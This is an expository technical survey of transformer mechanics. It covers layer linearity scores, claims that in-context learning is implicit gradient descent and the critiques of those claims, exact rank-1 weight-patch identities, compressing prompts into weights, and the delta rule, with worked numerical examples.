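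A layer could be close to linear even though it contains a softmax, layer norms and an MLP block. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured this in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. They collected the residual stream of many tokens before a layer, $X$, and after it, $Y$, subtracted the means and scaled both matrices to have norm 1, giving $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The linearity score is

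$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2,$$

which is the share of the variation in $Y$ that the best linear map can predict from $X$. It was as high as 0.99.

Most of this comes from the residual connection, $Y = X + F$, because the layer outputs $F$ were small. Suppose $F$ is a tenth as large as $X$ and no linear map can predict any of it. For example, $X$ could be a single number $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, with the layer adding $0.07\,(x^2-1)$, which is uncorrelated with $x$. The unpredictable share of the variance of $Y$ is then $0.01/1.01$, so the score is 0.99, even though the score for $F$ alone is zero.

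Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the residual stream and found that the score for $F$ alone was clearly lower. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B to answer yes-or-no questions raised the score for $F$ by 0.38 on average, so it can't have been above 0.62 before. Fine-tuning raised this score in all 28 combinations of model and task they tried, whereas the score for the whole stream had gradually fallen during pretraining.

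They also used the linearity scores to choose which layers to remove. Removing a few of the most linear layers did little damage, and replacing them with linear maps trained to match the originals raised perplexity less than removal alone. But these layers are the easiest to remove, and the method shrinks a model only slightly. A high score on the whole residual stream may also just mean that a layer adds little to it, in which case removing the layer works nearly as well as replacing it with any linear map.

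Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replace only attention layers with linear maps. For each layer, they estimate the linear map with the smallest expected squared error and compute an upper bound on that error from the correlations between the layer's inputs and outputs. They then replace the layers with the lowest bounds. They do no training afterwards, so success is evidence that the chosen layers were already close to linear on ordinary inputs in the original model. It is not evidence that the other layers were.

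### Linear maps in place of MLP blocks

If every MLP block were linear, the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues would cover the whole model, with only the attention patterns and norms held fixed. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) also identifies the MLP blocks as the main obstacle to such a decomposition, and fits a linear regression from each block's inputs to its outputs. The fits weren't good enough to suggest that the model bypasses its nonlinearity.

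Such a fit works worst for neurons that respond to something rare and so are active for few tokens. If a neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$, a simpler function similar to GELU, and $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the neuron is active for half of the tokens, and the best straight line explains 73% of the variance of its output. If the mean of $x$ is $-2$ instead, the neuron is active for about 2% of the tokens, and the best line explains only 9%.

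Razzhigaev and colleagues found this pattern of errors in whole layers. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear map was close for most tokens and far off for a few. They suggest that rare features on those few tokens strongly influence what the model does. Since the linearity score adds up squared errors over all tokens, it can stay near 1 even if the map fails on all of those few tokens.

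## Do pretrained language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks only on regression prompts, so a regression method was all they needed to learn. A language model trains on ordinary text, but it also improves at a task when its prompt contains solved examples. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the strongest claim about why. They proposed that a GPT model computes something like gradients as it reads the examples and applies them to itself through attention, which makes prompting an implicit form of fine-tuning (further training on the task). On this view, gradient descent adjusts the language model itself rather than a small linear model inside it.

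### The dual form of a trained linear layer

The argument starts from an exact identity about ordinary training. Take a linear layer $y = Wx$ anywhere in a network. As in linear regression, a gradient step on a training input $x_t$ adds an outer product, $e_t x_t^\top$, to the weights. For a general loss $L$ and learning rate $\eta$, the error signal is $e_t = -\eta\,\partial L/\partial y_t$. After $T$ steps from $W_0$, the layer maps a new input $x$ to

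$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^T e_t\,(x_t^\top x).$$

The sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* proves this for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, regardless of the rest of the network, and traces the result to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964.

Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the example tokens and $X$ those of the query text. A softmax head outputs

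$$W_V[X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

At this point they remove the softmax and the scaling factor, "for ease of qualitative analysis", and the expression splits into two parts:

$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q.$$

They identify $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ with what the head does zero-shot, when the prompt contains no examples. The examples contribute $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$, a sum of outer products like the one that training adds to a linear layer.

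The split no longer holds once the softmax is restored. If the examples receive a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the head outputs $(1-\lambda)$ times its average over the query text plus $\lambda$ times its average over the examples. The examples therefore shrink the original output as well as add to it, and because $\lambda$ depends on $q$, their effect generally can't be written as one fixed update matrix. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way. Depth is also a problem, because above the first layer the vectors in $X$ and the query $q$ already contain information from the examples, so $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is no longer the zero-shot matrix.

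Even with linear attention and a single layer, the result shows very little about learning, because the derivation doesn't establish that the values $W_Vx'_i$ are errors. Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients" by analogy. Any sum $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ is a gradient step on some regression problem, such as the one with the keys $k_i$ as inputs and $W_0k_i + v_i$ as targets. The error at $W_0$ is then $v_i$, and one step on half the summed squared error, with a learning rate of 1, adds $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$. This works for random weights too, and the targets need not be related to the labels in the prompt.

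*In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents an equivalence in which a single linearised attention layer takes one gradient step "with a specific dataset", with no assumptions about the weights. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues requires very particular weights, but these make it more informative because its values are then the prediction errors on the labels actually given.

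### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

Whether the analogy describes real models is therefore an empirical question. Dai and colleagues tested it on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text-classification datasets and up to 32 examples per prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same examples, keeping the process as similar to prompting as possible. They updated only the key and value matrices and trained on each example once, in the order of the prompt.

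Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning. The smaller model's average accuracy over the six datasets was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt. The comparison partly favoured prompting, because Dai and colleagues chose the set of examples that gave prompting the best validation score, though they also tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning.

Their case for similarity rests on four measures:

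- Of the queries that fine-tuning got right and the zero-shot model got wrong, prompting also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.
- The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 and 0.23, against about zero for random changes.
- Within the query text, the attention weights under prompting resembled those of the fine-tuned model more than those of the original (0.44 against 0.34 in the smaller model).
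- The two methods ranked the example tokens somewhat alike by attention, with a rank correlation of about 0.2.

The overlap in correct answers is weak evidence. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the overlap was 91.8% for the smaller model, but prompting was right on 92.7% of all queries. A method that accurate would share most of fine-tuning's correct answers even if it worked in a different way.

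Dai and colleagues also modelled a new kind of attention on gradient descent with momentum. It adds a running average of earlier values to the output. In models trained from scratch, it raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as further support, but also note that the running average strengthens the preference for recent tokens, which helps language modelling anyway.

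### Random noise and untrained networks

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes to the attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output.

Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and suppose that prompting and fine-tuning each add unrelated random noise, $r$ and $r'$. The right score is zero. In high dimensions $r$, $r'$ and $z$ are almost perpendicular to each other. If both noise vectors have squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$, then $z+r$ has squared length $4\lVert z\rVert^2$, so it is twice as long as $z$. The measured change is

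$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and for fine-tuning it is the same with $r'$. Both changes now contain $-z$, which normalisation put there. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{(r-z)^\top(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14.$$

Pure noise thus scores higher than the 0.19 that Dai and colleagues reported for this model. The score depends on the length of the noise vectors. It is about 0.15 when $r$ and $r'$ are as long as $z$, and approaches one half when they are very long. Dai and colleagues' random baseline scored zero, presumably because they drew the change itself at random, so it didn't contain $-z$. When Deutch and colleagues left out the normalisation, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

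They made a similar correction to the attention weights. Dai and colleagues had compared the weights themselves, which look alike partly because both methods start from the same model. Comparing the *changes* in the weights lowered the average similarity from 0.435 to 0.267.

A similarity of 0.102 is still above zero. To find out whether it reflects anything the model learned, Deutch and colleagues ran the same comparison on networks with random weights. Such a network can't learn from a prompt, since that ability comes from pretraining. On SST2 the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05. Averages over the five datasets for which they give untrained scores are:

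| Network | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untrained, except embeddings and layer norms | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Training makes no difference to the similarity in attention outputs, so that similarity can't be evidence of a learned algorithm. The trained model scores higher on attention weights on average, mostly because of one dataset, SST5, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained network scored 0.05. Deutch and colleagues' claim that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is therefore too strong for attention weights.

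### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also point out that attention can't carry out ordinary fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from the layers below it, a restriction they call layer causality. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 3, for example, depends on the error at the model's output, which backpropagation carries down through all the later layers. To apply the same update while reading, layer 3 would need the results of layers that haven't run yet.

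One variant of gradient descent respects the order of a forward pass, in which each layer depends only on earlier layers. After each attention layer, the final layer norm and the unembedding turn the layer's output into an early prediction of the next token. The loss on that prediction updates only that layer's weights, and no gradient passes to the layers below. The model trains on one token at a time.

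This layer-wise variant resembled prompting more closely than ordinary gradient descent did. The average similarity of the changes in attention outputs was 0.167 for the layer-wise variant and 0.102 for ordinary gradient descent. For the changes in attention weights, it was 0.336 and 0.267. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, ordinary gradient descent was closer to prompting on both measures. Chen, Hu and colleagues also derive a layer-by-layer algorithm in their multi-layer analysis, although they start from linearised attention.

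The improvement may not come from layer causality. The variant produced larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that this alone raised the scores. A cosine similarity of 0.167 is also low. Two vectors with that similarity are about 80 degrees apart, and less than 3% of the squared length of one lies along the other. So in the settings they tried, a layer-wise gradient step doesn't account for most of the change that prompting makes to the attention outputs either.

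### From "some weights" to "the weights of a language model"

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two easily confused hypotheses. The weaker one is that, for a given task, some transformer weights exist that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. Researchers prove statements of this kind by constructing such weights. The stronger one is that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. They concede that the stronger hypothesis may be too much to expect, but nobody had specified which tasks or models a more modest version would cover.

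"Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?" gives two reasons to doubt that the constructions describe real weights. First, if the construction of von Oswald and colleagues were scaled up to the size of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Second, the weights of GPT-J, an older open model, kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its ability to learn from prompts stayed about the same, so that ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

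Neither point is strong evidence against gradient descent, because both tests rule out only the construction as written. Besides the symmetries inside each attention head, one can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust all the matrices to match. This would fill in nearly all the zeros without changing what a network computes.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models are known to be sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, so prompting and batch gradient descent are not the same algorithm.

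Shen and colleagues put eight AGNews examples in ten random orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's probability for each token in the vocabulary varied between orders. The probabilities varied much more when the model was prompted with the examples than when it was fine-tuned on them, even with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can depend on order because they process the examples in small batches. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

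Deutch and colleagues point out in reply that training on the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues did in their baseline, restores order sensitivity. Shen and colleagues' comparison with stochastic gradient descent and Adam may not answer this, because they trained for 200 passes over the eight examples and took their first measurement after 20. Order mattered less as training went on, which makes sense, since a model of this size can fit eight examples in any order. A single pass, which is closer to reading a prompt once, would probably depend more on order.

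A causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, can also make a network that takes gradient steps depend on the order of its examples. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a deep stack of linear attention layers that use the gradient-descent construction. If the examples can all attend to each other, the stack converges to the least-squares solution. With a causal mask, it converges to the result of online gradient descent, which updates its weights after each example.

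Suppose the prompt contains the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(1,4)$. Least squares gives a weight of 3 in either order. In the masked stack, the first token attends only to its own pair and reaches a weight of 2. Its remaining error is then zero, so it adds nothing to the second token's update. The second token therefore corrects only its own error, which takes the weight to 4. In the opposite order, the final weight is 2. The prediction depends entirely on which example comes last, even though every layer follows the gradient-descent construction.

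The order argument therefore rules out batch gradient descent on the examples as an exact account of prompting, but it doesn't rule out online or masked versions.

### Comparing the output probabilities

Accuracy alone can hide differences, so Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under prompting and after fine-tuning, using one, two, four or eight examples from four datasets. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed these tokens less than switching from prompting to any of the fine-tuned models.

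Fine-tuning did poorly with so little data. On AGNews, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Prompting reached roughly 69% with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt helps the model recognise a task it already knows, whereas fine-tuning on a few examples overfits.

In the paper's control experiment for the comparison of top tokens, most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and length of training also had little overlap. By this measure, two runs of gradient descent would count as different algorithms. Low overlap with prompting could therefore come from gradient descent with unsuitable settings or from something that isn't gradient descent.

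They also considered that gradient descent might act on only part of the model, so they fine-tuned just the value matrix of a single layer, chosen either from the middle of LLaMA-7B or from its last four layers. They found similar gaps. They acknowledge that trying every subset of the weights would have been computationally infeasible.

### Tests on newer models

The models in these three sets of tests date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 7 billion parameters. Later comparisons mostly support the same conclusion. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025), which shares two authors with the LLaMA-7B study, fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on the same examples it used as prompts. The attention outputs from fine-tuning and prompting had a low cosine similarity, lowest in the middle layers. The paper compared the outputs themselves, not their changes from zero-shot, so anything both kept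 from the original model should have raised the similarity.

They then trained the weights to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs before fine-tuning on the labels. With four training examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B reached 90% accuracy this way, compared with 65% for ordinary fine-tuning and 85% for prompting. Matching the attention outputs without fine-tuning on the labels gave 83%. A change to the weights can evidently achieve much of what a prompt does, but gradient descent on the labels alone doesn't produce that change.

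Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, also found that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning produced very different internal structures on a question-answering task. Prompting grouped the questions by meaning more clearly in the first half of the network, while fine-tuning separated the answers better in the second half.

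A comparison of outputs gave a more mixed result. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, using between 1 and 1,024 example strings. The grammars were new to the models, so they couldn't rely on recognising a familiar task. Prompted and fine-tuned models gave similar probabilities to strings when both had only partly learned the language, but the probabilities diverged as both improved. Similar outputs after a few examples may therefore mean only that neither method has learned much.

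### Learners inside the model

All these comparisons are with fine-tuning the language model or chosen parts of it. But Deutch and colleagues stress that the theory behind the regression results is about a shallow inner model, usually linear, fitted to the pairs in the prompt. Fitting this model usually doesn't conflict with layer causality, because each step needs only the results of the previous step.

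A language model could fit a small predictor to its internal representations of the examples and still fail every comparison above. Fine-tuning one value matrix of LLaMA-7B on the next-token loss doesn't test for this, because it trains a different model on a different loss. But the idea is very hard to refute if the predictor, its inputs and its loss are all left unspecified, since any linear attention head takes a gradient step on some regression problem.

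Comparing outputs is unlikely to answer the question. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves similarly both to classifiers trained by gradient descent and to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar examples and compute no gradients. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which language models, like people, showed the inverse frequency effect, where rare examples influence a learner more than common ones. This suggests that the models learn from prediction errors. It is more specific evidence than a cosine similarity, because a larger error produces a larger gradient step. However, surprising evidence also changes a Bayesian learner's beliefs more than expected evidence does, so the effect isn't unique to gradient descent.

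*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the analogy to reinforcement learning. It studies prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. It constructs attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as the REINFORCE algorithm does when it trains a model on rewards. The paper states that the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and it separately measures how strong the correspondence is in practice.

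## Are there exact identities for the full transformer block?

Dai and colleagues had to remove the softmax to write the effect of a prompt's examples as a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a weight change that exactly reproduces a prompt's effect in a model that keeps the softmax, the MLP block and layer norm. The change is to the MLP weights instead of the attention weights, and it is different for every token.

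### A prompt as a rank-1 patch

Take one token of a prompt. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for this token on its own, and $a_C$ the output when the context $C$ precedes it. The MLP block multiplies this vector by its first matrix, $W$, and in the simplest version of the theorem, which has no residual connection, everything afterwards depends only on the product. To reproduce the effect of the context without the context, it is enough to find a matrix $\Delta$ with $(W+\Delta)\,a = W a_C$. One solution is

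$$\Delta = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. This patch is a single outer product, so its rank is one, and it exists whenever $a$ isn't zero. Many other matrices also solve the equation. Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries, and that it doesn't change what $W$ does to vectors perpendicular to $a$.

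For example, let $a = (1,1)$ and suppose the context changes it to $a_C = (3,1)$. With the matrix $W$ below, $W(a_C-a) = (2,4)$, so

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\7\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

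The MLP's nonlinearity receives $(3,7)$ either way, so it can be any function. The derivation also uses only the two outputs of attention. Dherin and colleagues point out that a recurrent network or a state-space model could replace attention.

### Residual connections, layer norm and later blocks

A residual connection also carries the attention output around the MLP, so the patched block is missing the difference $a_C - a$, which is $(2,0)$ in the example. Dherin and colleagues add this difference to the MLP's output bias. In a stack of blocks, they patch the blocks in order. Once each block gives the right output, the next receives the right input for the token.

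They say their blocks normalise before each layer, as modern transformers do, but their equations normalise after each residual addition, as the 2017 transformer did. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers blocks that normalise before each layer. The patch is then $W(g-f)f^\top/\lVert f\rVert^2$, where $f$ and $g$ are the MLP's full inputs, after normalisation, without and with the context.

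The theorem also covers every block and every position in the prompt. When given only the last token, the patched block can produce the output that the original block gives for an earlier token in context. This works because the formula holds for any two vectors $f$ and $g$, as long as $f$ isn't zero.

Llama and Google's open Gemma models have no output bias to absorb the residual difference. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) put this difference into a rank-1 patch to the MLP's output matrix for Llama. Gemma also normalises the MLP's output, so they change the learned scale of that norm instead. This requires dividing by each entry of the normalised output, so no entry can be zero, and very small entries cause rounding problems. An exact patch would be impossible if the norm had no learned scale, though they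 say no real architecture has this design.

All three groups checked the algebra numerically. In Dherin and colleagues' ten-layer transformer, trained on in-context linear regression, the outputs with the context and with the patches agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour found a close match in every block of a five-layer regression model at several stages of training. Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars and recomputed the patches for every new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model run without the prompt always chose the same token as the original model run with it. With 16-bit numbers, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. Because the result is an algebraic identity, any mismatch in these tests could come only from programming mistakes or rounding errors.

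### What the patch rules out

Dherin and colleagues state that their result is valid for any prompt and any weights, "including initialization". The patch therefore exists even when the prompt is random text or full of wrong examples, or when the network is untrained. Because models that learn nothing from their examples and models that learn the task perfectly both have such a patch, no observation of a model's behaviour could contradict the identity.

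The identity also can't predict an output, because the formula contains $a_C$. The attention layer has to process the whole context before the patch that replaces it can be computed.

Changing a matrix's output for one vector never requires more than a rank-1 update. This is enough to explain why the patch resembles ROME, a technique that edits a fact in a language model by a rank-1 change to an MLP matrix, because both set a matrix's output for one vector. Dherin and colleagues, who make this comparison, nevertheless call the patch's rank surprising and suggest that rank-1 matrices may be central to how models process information.

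The location of the patch is just as uninformative. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would give the same outputs. They add that one could in theory put the effect of the entire context into the last layer, and conclude that the equivalence doesn't imply the model runs this learning algorithm.

The patch is also specific to its token. Suppose a second token has the attention output $(1,0)$ without the context and $(0,2)$ with it. The MLP's first matrix should produce $W(0,2)^\top = (0,2)$, but the patch from the first token gives $(2,4)$. The second token needs its own patch, with $-1$ in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

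### Gradient descent on a loss with no minimum

As the context grows one token at a time, the patched matrix takes the values $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$. Dherin and colleagues show that each step is a gradient step on the loss $L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$, where the matrix $G_i$ depends on how much token $i+1$ changes the attention output.

Dherin and colleagues also point out, in a remark after the proposition, that *any* sequence of additive updates has this form. Suppose a single weight goes from 2 to 5 and then to 1. With a learning rate of 1, these are gradient steps on the losses $-3W$ and $4W$. Both losses are linear, so neither has a minimum, and one can write them down only after seeing the weight move. They say the content of their proposition lies instead in the structure of $G_i$, which measures each token's marginal effect.

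The updates correspond to a recognisable objective only under the earlier restrictions. With linear attention, specially chosen weights and an MLP reduced to one linear layer, they add up to one gradient step on the squared error, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. Dherin and colleagues say that an exact result of this kind appears intractable for general nonlinear models.

They therefore turned to experiments, whose results the identity doesn't guarantee. They fine-tuned the MLP matrix of a one-layer regression transformer on the prompt's examples, one at a time, and compared the resulting weight changes with the patches. Both lowered the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence about a small model trained for regression. Measuring how much of the alignment comes from training would require an untrained network as a control, like the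 one Deutch and colleagues used.

They also replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network. The steps between successive patches shrank towards zero with attention but not with the recurrent network, and they take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But softmax attention computes an average, so each additional token changes the result less as the prompt gets longer, whether or not the model has learned anything. With linear attention, where the updates are provably gradient descent on the squared error, the steps don't shrink at all, because each is one example's gradient at the *starting* weights.

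### Softmax attention as a step on an infinite model

The dual form of a trained linear layer has a softmax counterpart. Ren and Liu treat a softmax head as a model $W\phi(u)$ after one gradient step, where $\phi$ is the infinite feature map of the exponential. For keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i^\top W\phi(k_i).$$

One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ from zero weights gives $W = \frac1D\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$. Applying $W$ to $\phi(q)$ gives the softmax output, because $\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q) = \exp(k_i^\top q)$ and $D$ is the softmax denominator. This does not require special weights or a special input format.

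This loss is also linear in the weights. Ren and Liu note that $W$ can grow without limit unless layer norm prevents it. The loss's "labels" are the head's own values, which may be unrelated to the answers in the prompt. $D$ depends on the query, although Ren and Liu call it a constant, so each query has its own loss. With the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, $D$ is $1+e \approx 3.72$ for the query $(0,1)$ and $2e \approx 5.44$ for the query $(1,0)$.

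The gradient-descent reading gave Ren and Liu a testable idea, but it didn't correctly predict what would help. To keep $W$ from growing, they added a penalty on its size to the loss, which corresponds to a small change in the attention formula, and trained the modified layer on linear regression. The penalty made the results worse. Training converged faster when they reversed the sign to reward large weights, which they acknowledge was somewhat contrary to their intention.

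### Freezing the nonlinear parts for one prompt

The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues fixes the attention patterns at their values for one prompt. If we also fix the layer norm divisors and, in MLP blocks that use $\max(0,x)$, which neurons are active, the whole network becomes a linear map (plus a constant if there are biases). On that prompt, the map gives exactly the original network's output.

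Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). To build a graph for a chosen prompt, researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and replace the MLP blocks with a larger set of more interpretable features. They add an error term for the difference between the MLPs' output and the features' output, so the model's output on that prompt stays exact. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, and they can draw it as an arrow with a number on it.

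In the two-token example with the values 3 and 5 and the query $(0,1)$, the frozen attention weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the output is 4.46. If the second value rises to 6, the frozen map gives 5.19, which is correct because the weights don't depend on the values. If the query changes to $(0,-1)$, the frozen map still gives 4.46, but the real head gives 3.54. The frozen map can therefore help predict the effect of a change that hardly affects the attention patterns and norms. Even then the error can be large, as Baroni and colleagues found when they fixed only the final norm of GPT-2 small.

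### What each identity predicts about a new prompt

| Identity | Applies to | Rules out | Prediction for a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 patch (Dherin and colleagues) | Any block with a nonzero MLP input | Nothing | None until attention has read the prompt |
| Softmax head as a gradient step (Ren and Liu) | Any softmax head, with infinite features | Outputs that aren't softmax averages of the values | The head's output, as the attention formula already gives it |
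| Frozen linear map | One prompt at a time | Nothing on that prompt | An estimate, good if attention and norms barely change |
| Gradient-descent construction (von Oswald and colleagues) | Linear attention with special weights and inputs | Every answer except that of the gradient step | An exact answer from the examples alone |

The last row has by far the most conditions, and it is the only one that predicts the output without running any part of the network. For the pairs $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$ and the query 3, the construction with a rate of 0.4 had to output 24. Any other number would have shown that the network wasn't taking that step. The rank-1 patch would fit 24, 6 or any other output.

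### One patch for many queries

The researchers behind the rank-1 patch argue that it is useful even if it doesn't reveal the model's algorithm. They hope to use it to compress prompts: if a single fixed patch could replace an instruction, the model wouldn't have to read that instruction again for every query. Such a patch $M$ can fail, so it makes a real claim about the model. Dherin and colleagues choose it by least squares over a set of sample queries,

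$$\min_M \sum_k \lVert M a_k - W(a_{C,k} - a_k)\rVert^2.$$

For the two tokens in the earlier example, this gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + M = \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\2&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which produces the right results, $(3,7)$ and $(0,2)$, for both. But with vectors of length $d$, one matrix can fit any $d$ linearly independent inputs, whatever the context did to them. Only further queries test the patch. For a third token with attention output $(0,1)$, it predicts $(3,5)$, and that may be wrong. In a one-layer regression model, Dherin and colleagues found that the gap between sample queries and new ones narrowed as they increased the sample to 100.

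In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested fixed patches in Gemma 3 1B. Patches built from ten examples replaced the instructions to add or multiply three single-digit numbers with no loss of accuracy, but each step was tested on only 20 new problems and the paper reports the best of ten steps. When a patch replaced an instruction to rewrite toxic sentences, the output was about as non-toxic as with the full prompt (6.2% toxic against 6.7%) but kept less of the original meaning. Word-by-word translation from French scored 92.7% with the patch and 97.4% with the full prompt. Accuracy at naming a country's capital fell from 79.0% to 47.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of these results as "highly comparable" to full prompting.

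They also present the theory as a justification for steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. A common method averages the difference between activations with and without an instruction, and the best fixed bias patch is the same average. But the mean of any set of vectors minimises the total squared distance to them. This explains why one would average, but not why a single vector works across many prompts.

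The hardest test was to store a made-up dictionary of 32 entries. The patched model retrieved 91% of the entries when the questions had the same wording as those used to compute the patch, and 42.7% when the wording was different. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on particular prompt structures.

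## Can models be built so that the identity holds?

Mazzawi and colleagues tried to store a dictionary in the weights of a finished model that had no matrix designed to hold one. Designers can instead give a model such a matrix from the start, with an update rule that equals a known algorithm for any weights, so nobody has to check whether training finds a special setting. But the identity covers only the parts designed this way, and the design can reduce performance.

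### The delta rule

Plain linear attention adds $vk^\top$ to its state at every token, regardless of what the state already contains. The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues used to improve it, first reads what the state returns for the key. It treats the state $S$ as a linear model that should map $k$ to $v$, with the loss

$$L(S) = \tfrac12\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2.$$

A small change $D$ in the state changes this loss by about $(Sk-v)^\top D k$, so the gradient is $(Sk-v)k^\top$. One gradient step with learning rate $\beta$ is therefore

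$$S \leftarrow S - \beta\,(Sk-v)\,k^\top = S\,(I - \beta kk^\top) + \beta\, vk^\top.$$

This is the delta rule, and it equals a gradient step for any keys, values and prompt. *A Brief History of Linear Attention* (Jianlin Su, 2025) traces it to the Widrow-Hoff algorithm of the 1960s. Plain linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on the loss $-v^\top Sk$, which has no minimum. The delta rule's loss is lowest when the state returns exactly $v$ for the key $k$.

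Suppose the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the values 3 and 7, so the state is $(3,7)$. A new token has the key $(1,0)$ and the value 5. Plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so the state becomes $(8,7)$ and returns 8 for this key. The delta rule instead uses the error between the value the state returns and the new value, which is $3-5=-2$. With $\beta = 1$, it adds $2\cdot(1,0)$ and the state becomes $(5,7)$, which replaces the old value with the new one and leaves the other value unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, the key would return 4.

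Overlapping keys still interfere, as in the earlier example where storing a second value changed the first from 3 to 4. The learning rate also has to suit the key's length, because a step multiplies the error by $1-\beta\lVert k\rVert^2$. For a key of length 2 and $\beta = 1$, that factor is $-3$, so the error triples in size. Models that use the rule therefore usually scale keys to length one and keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

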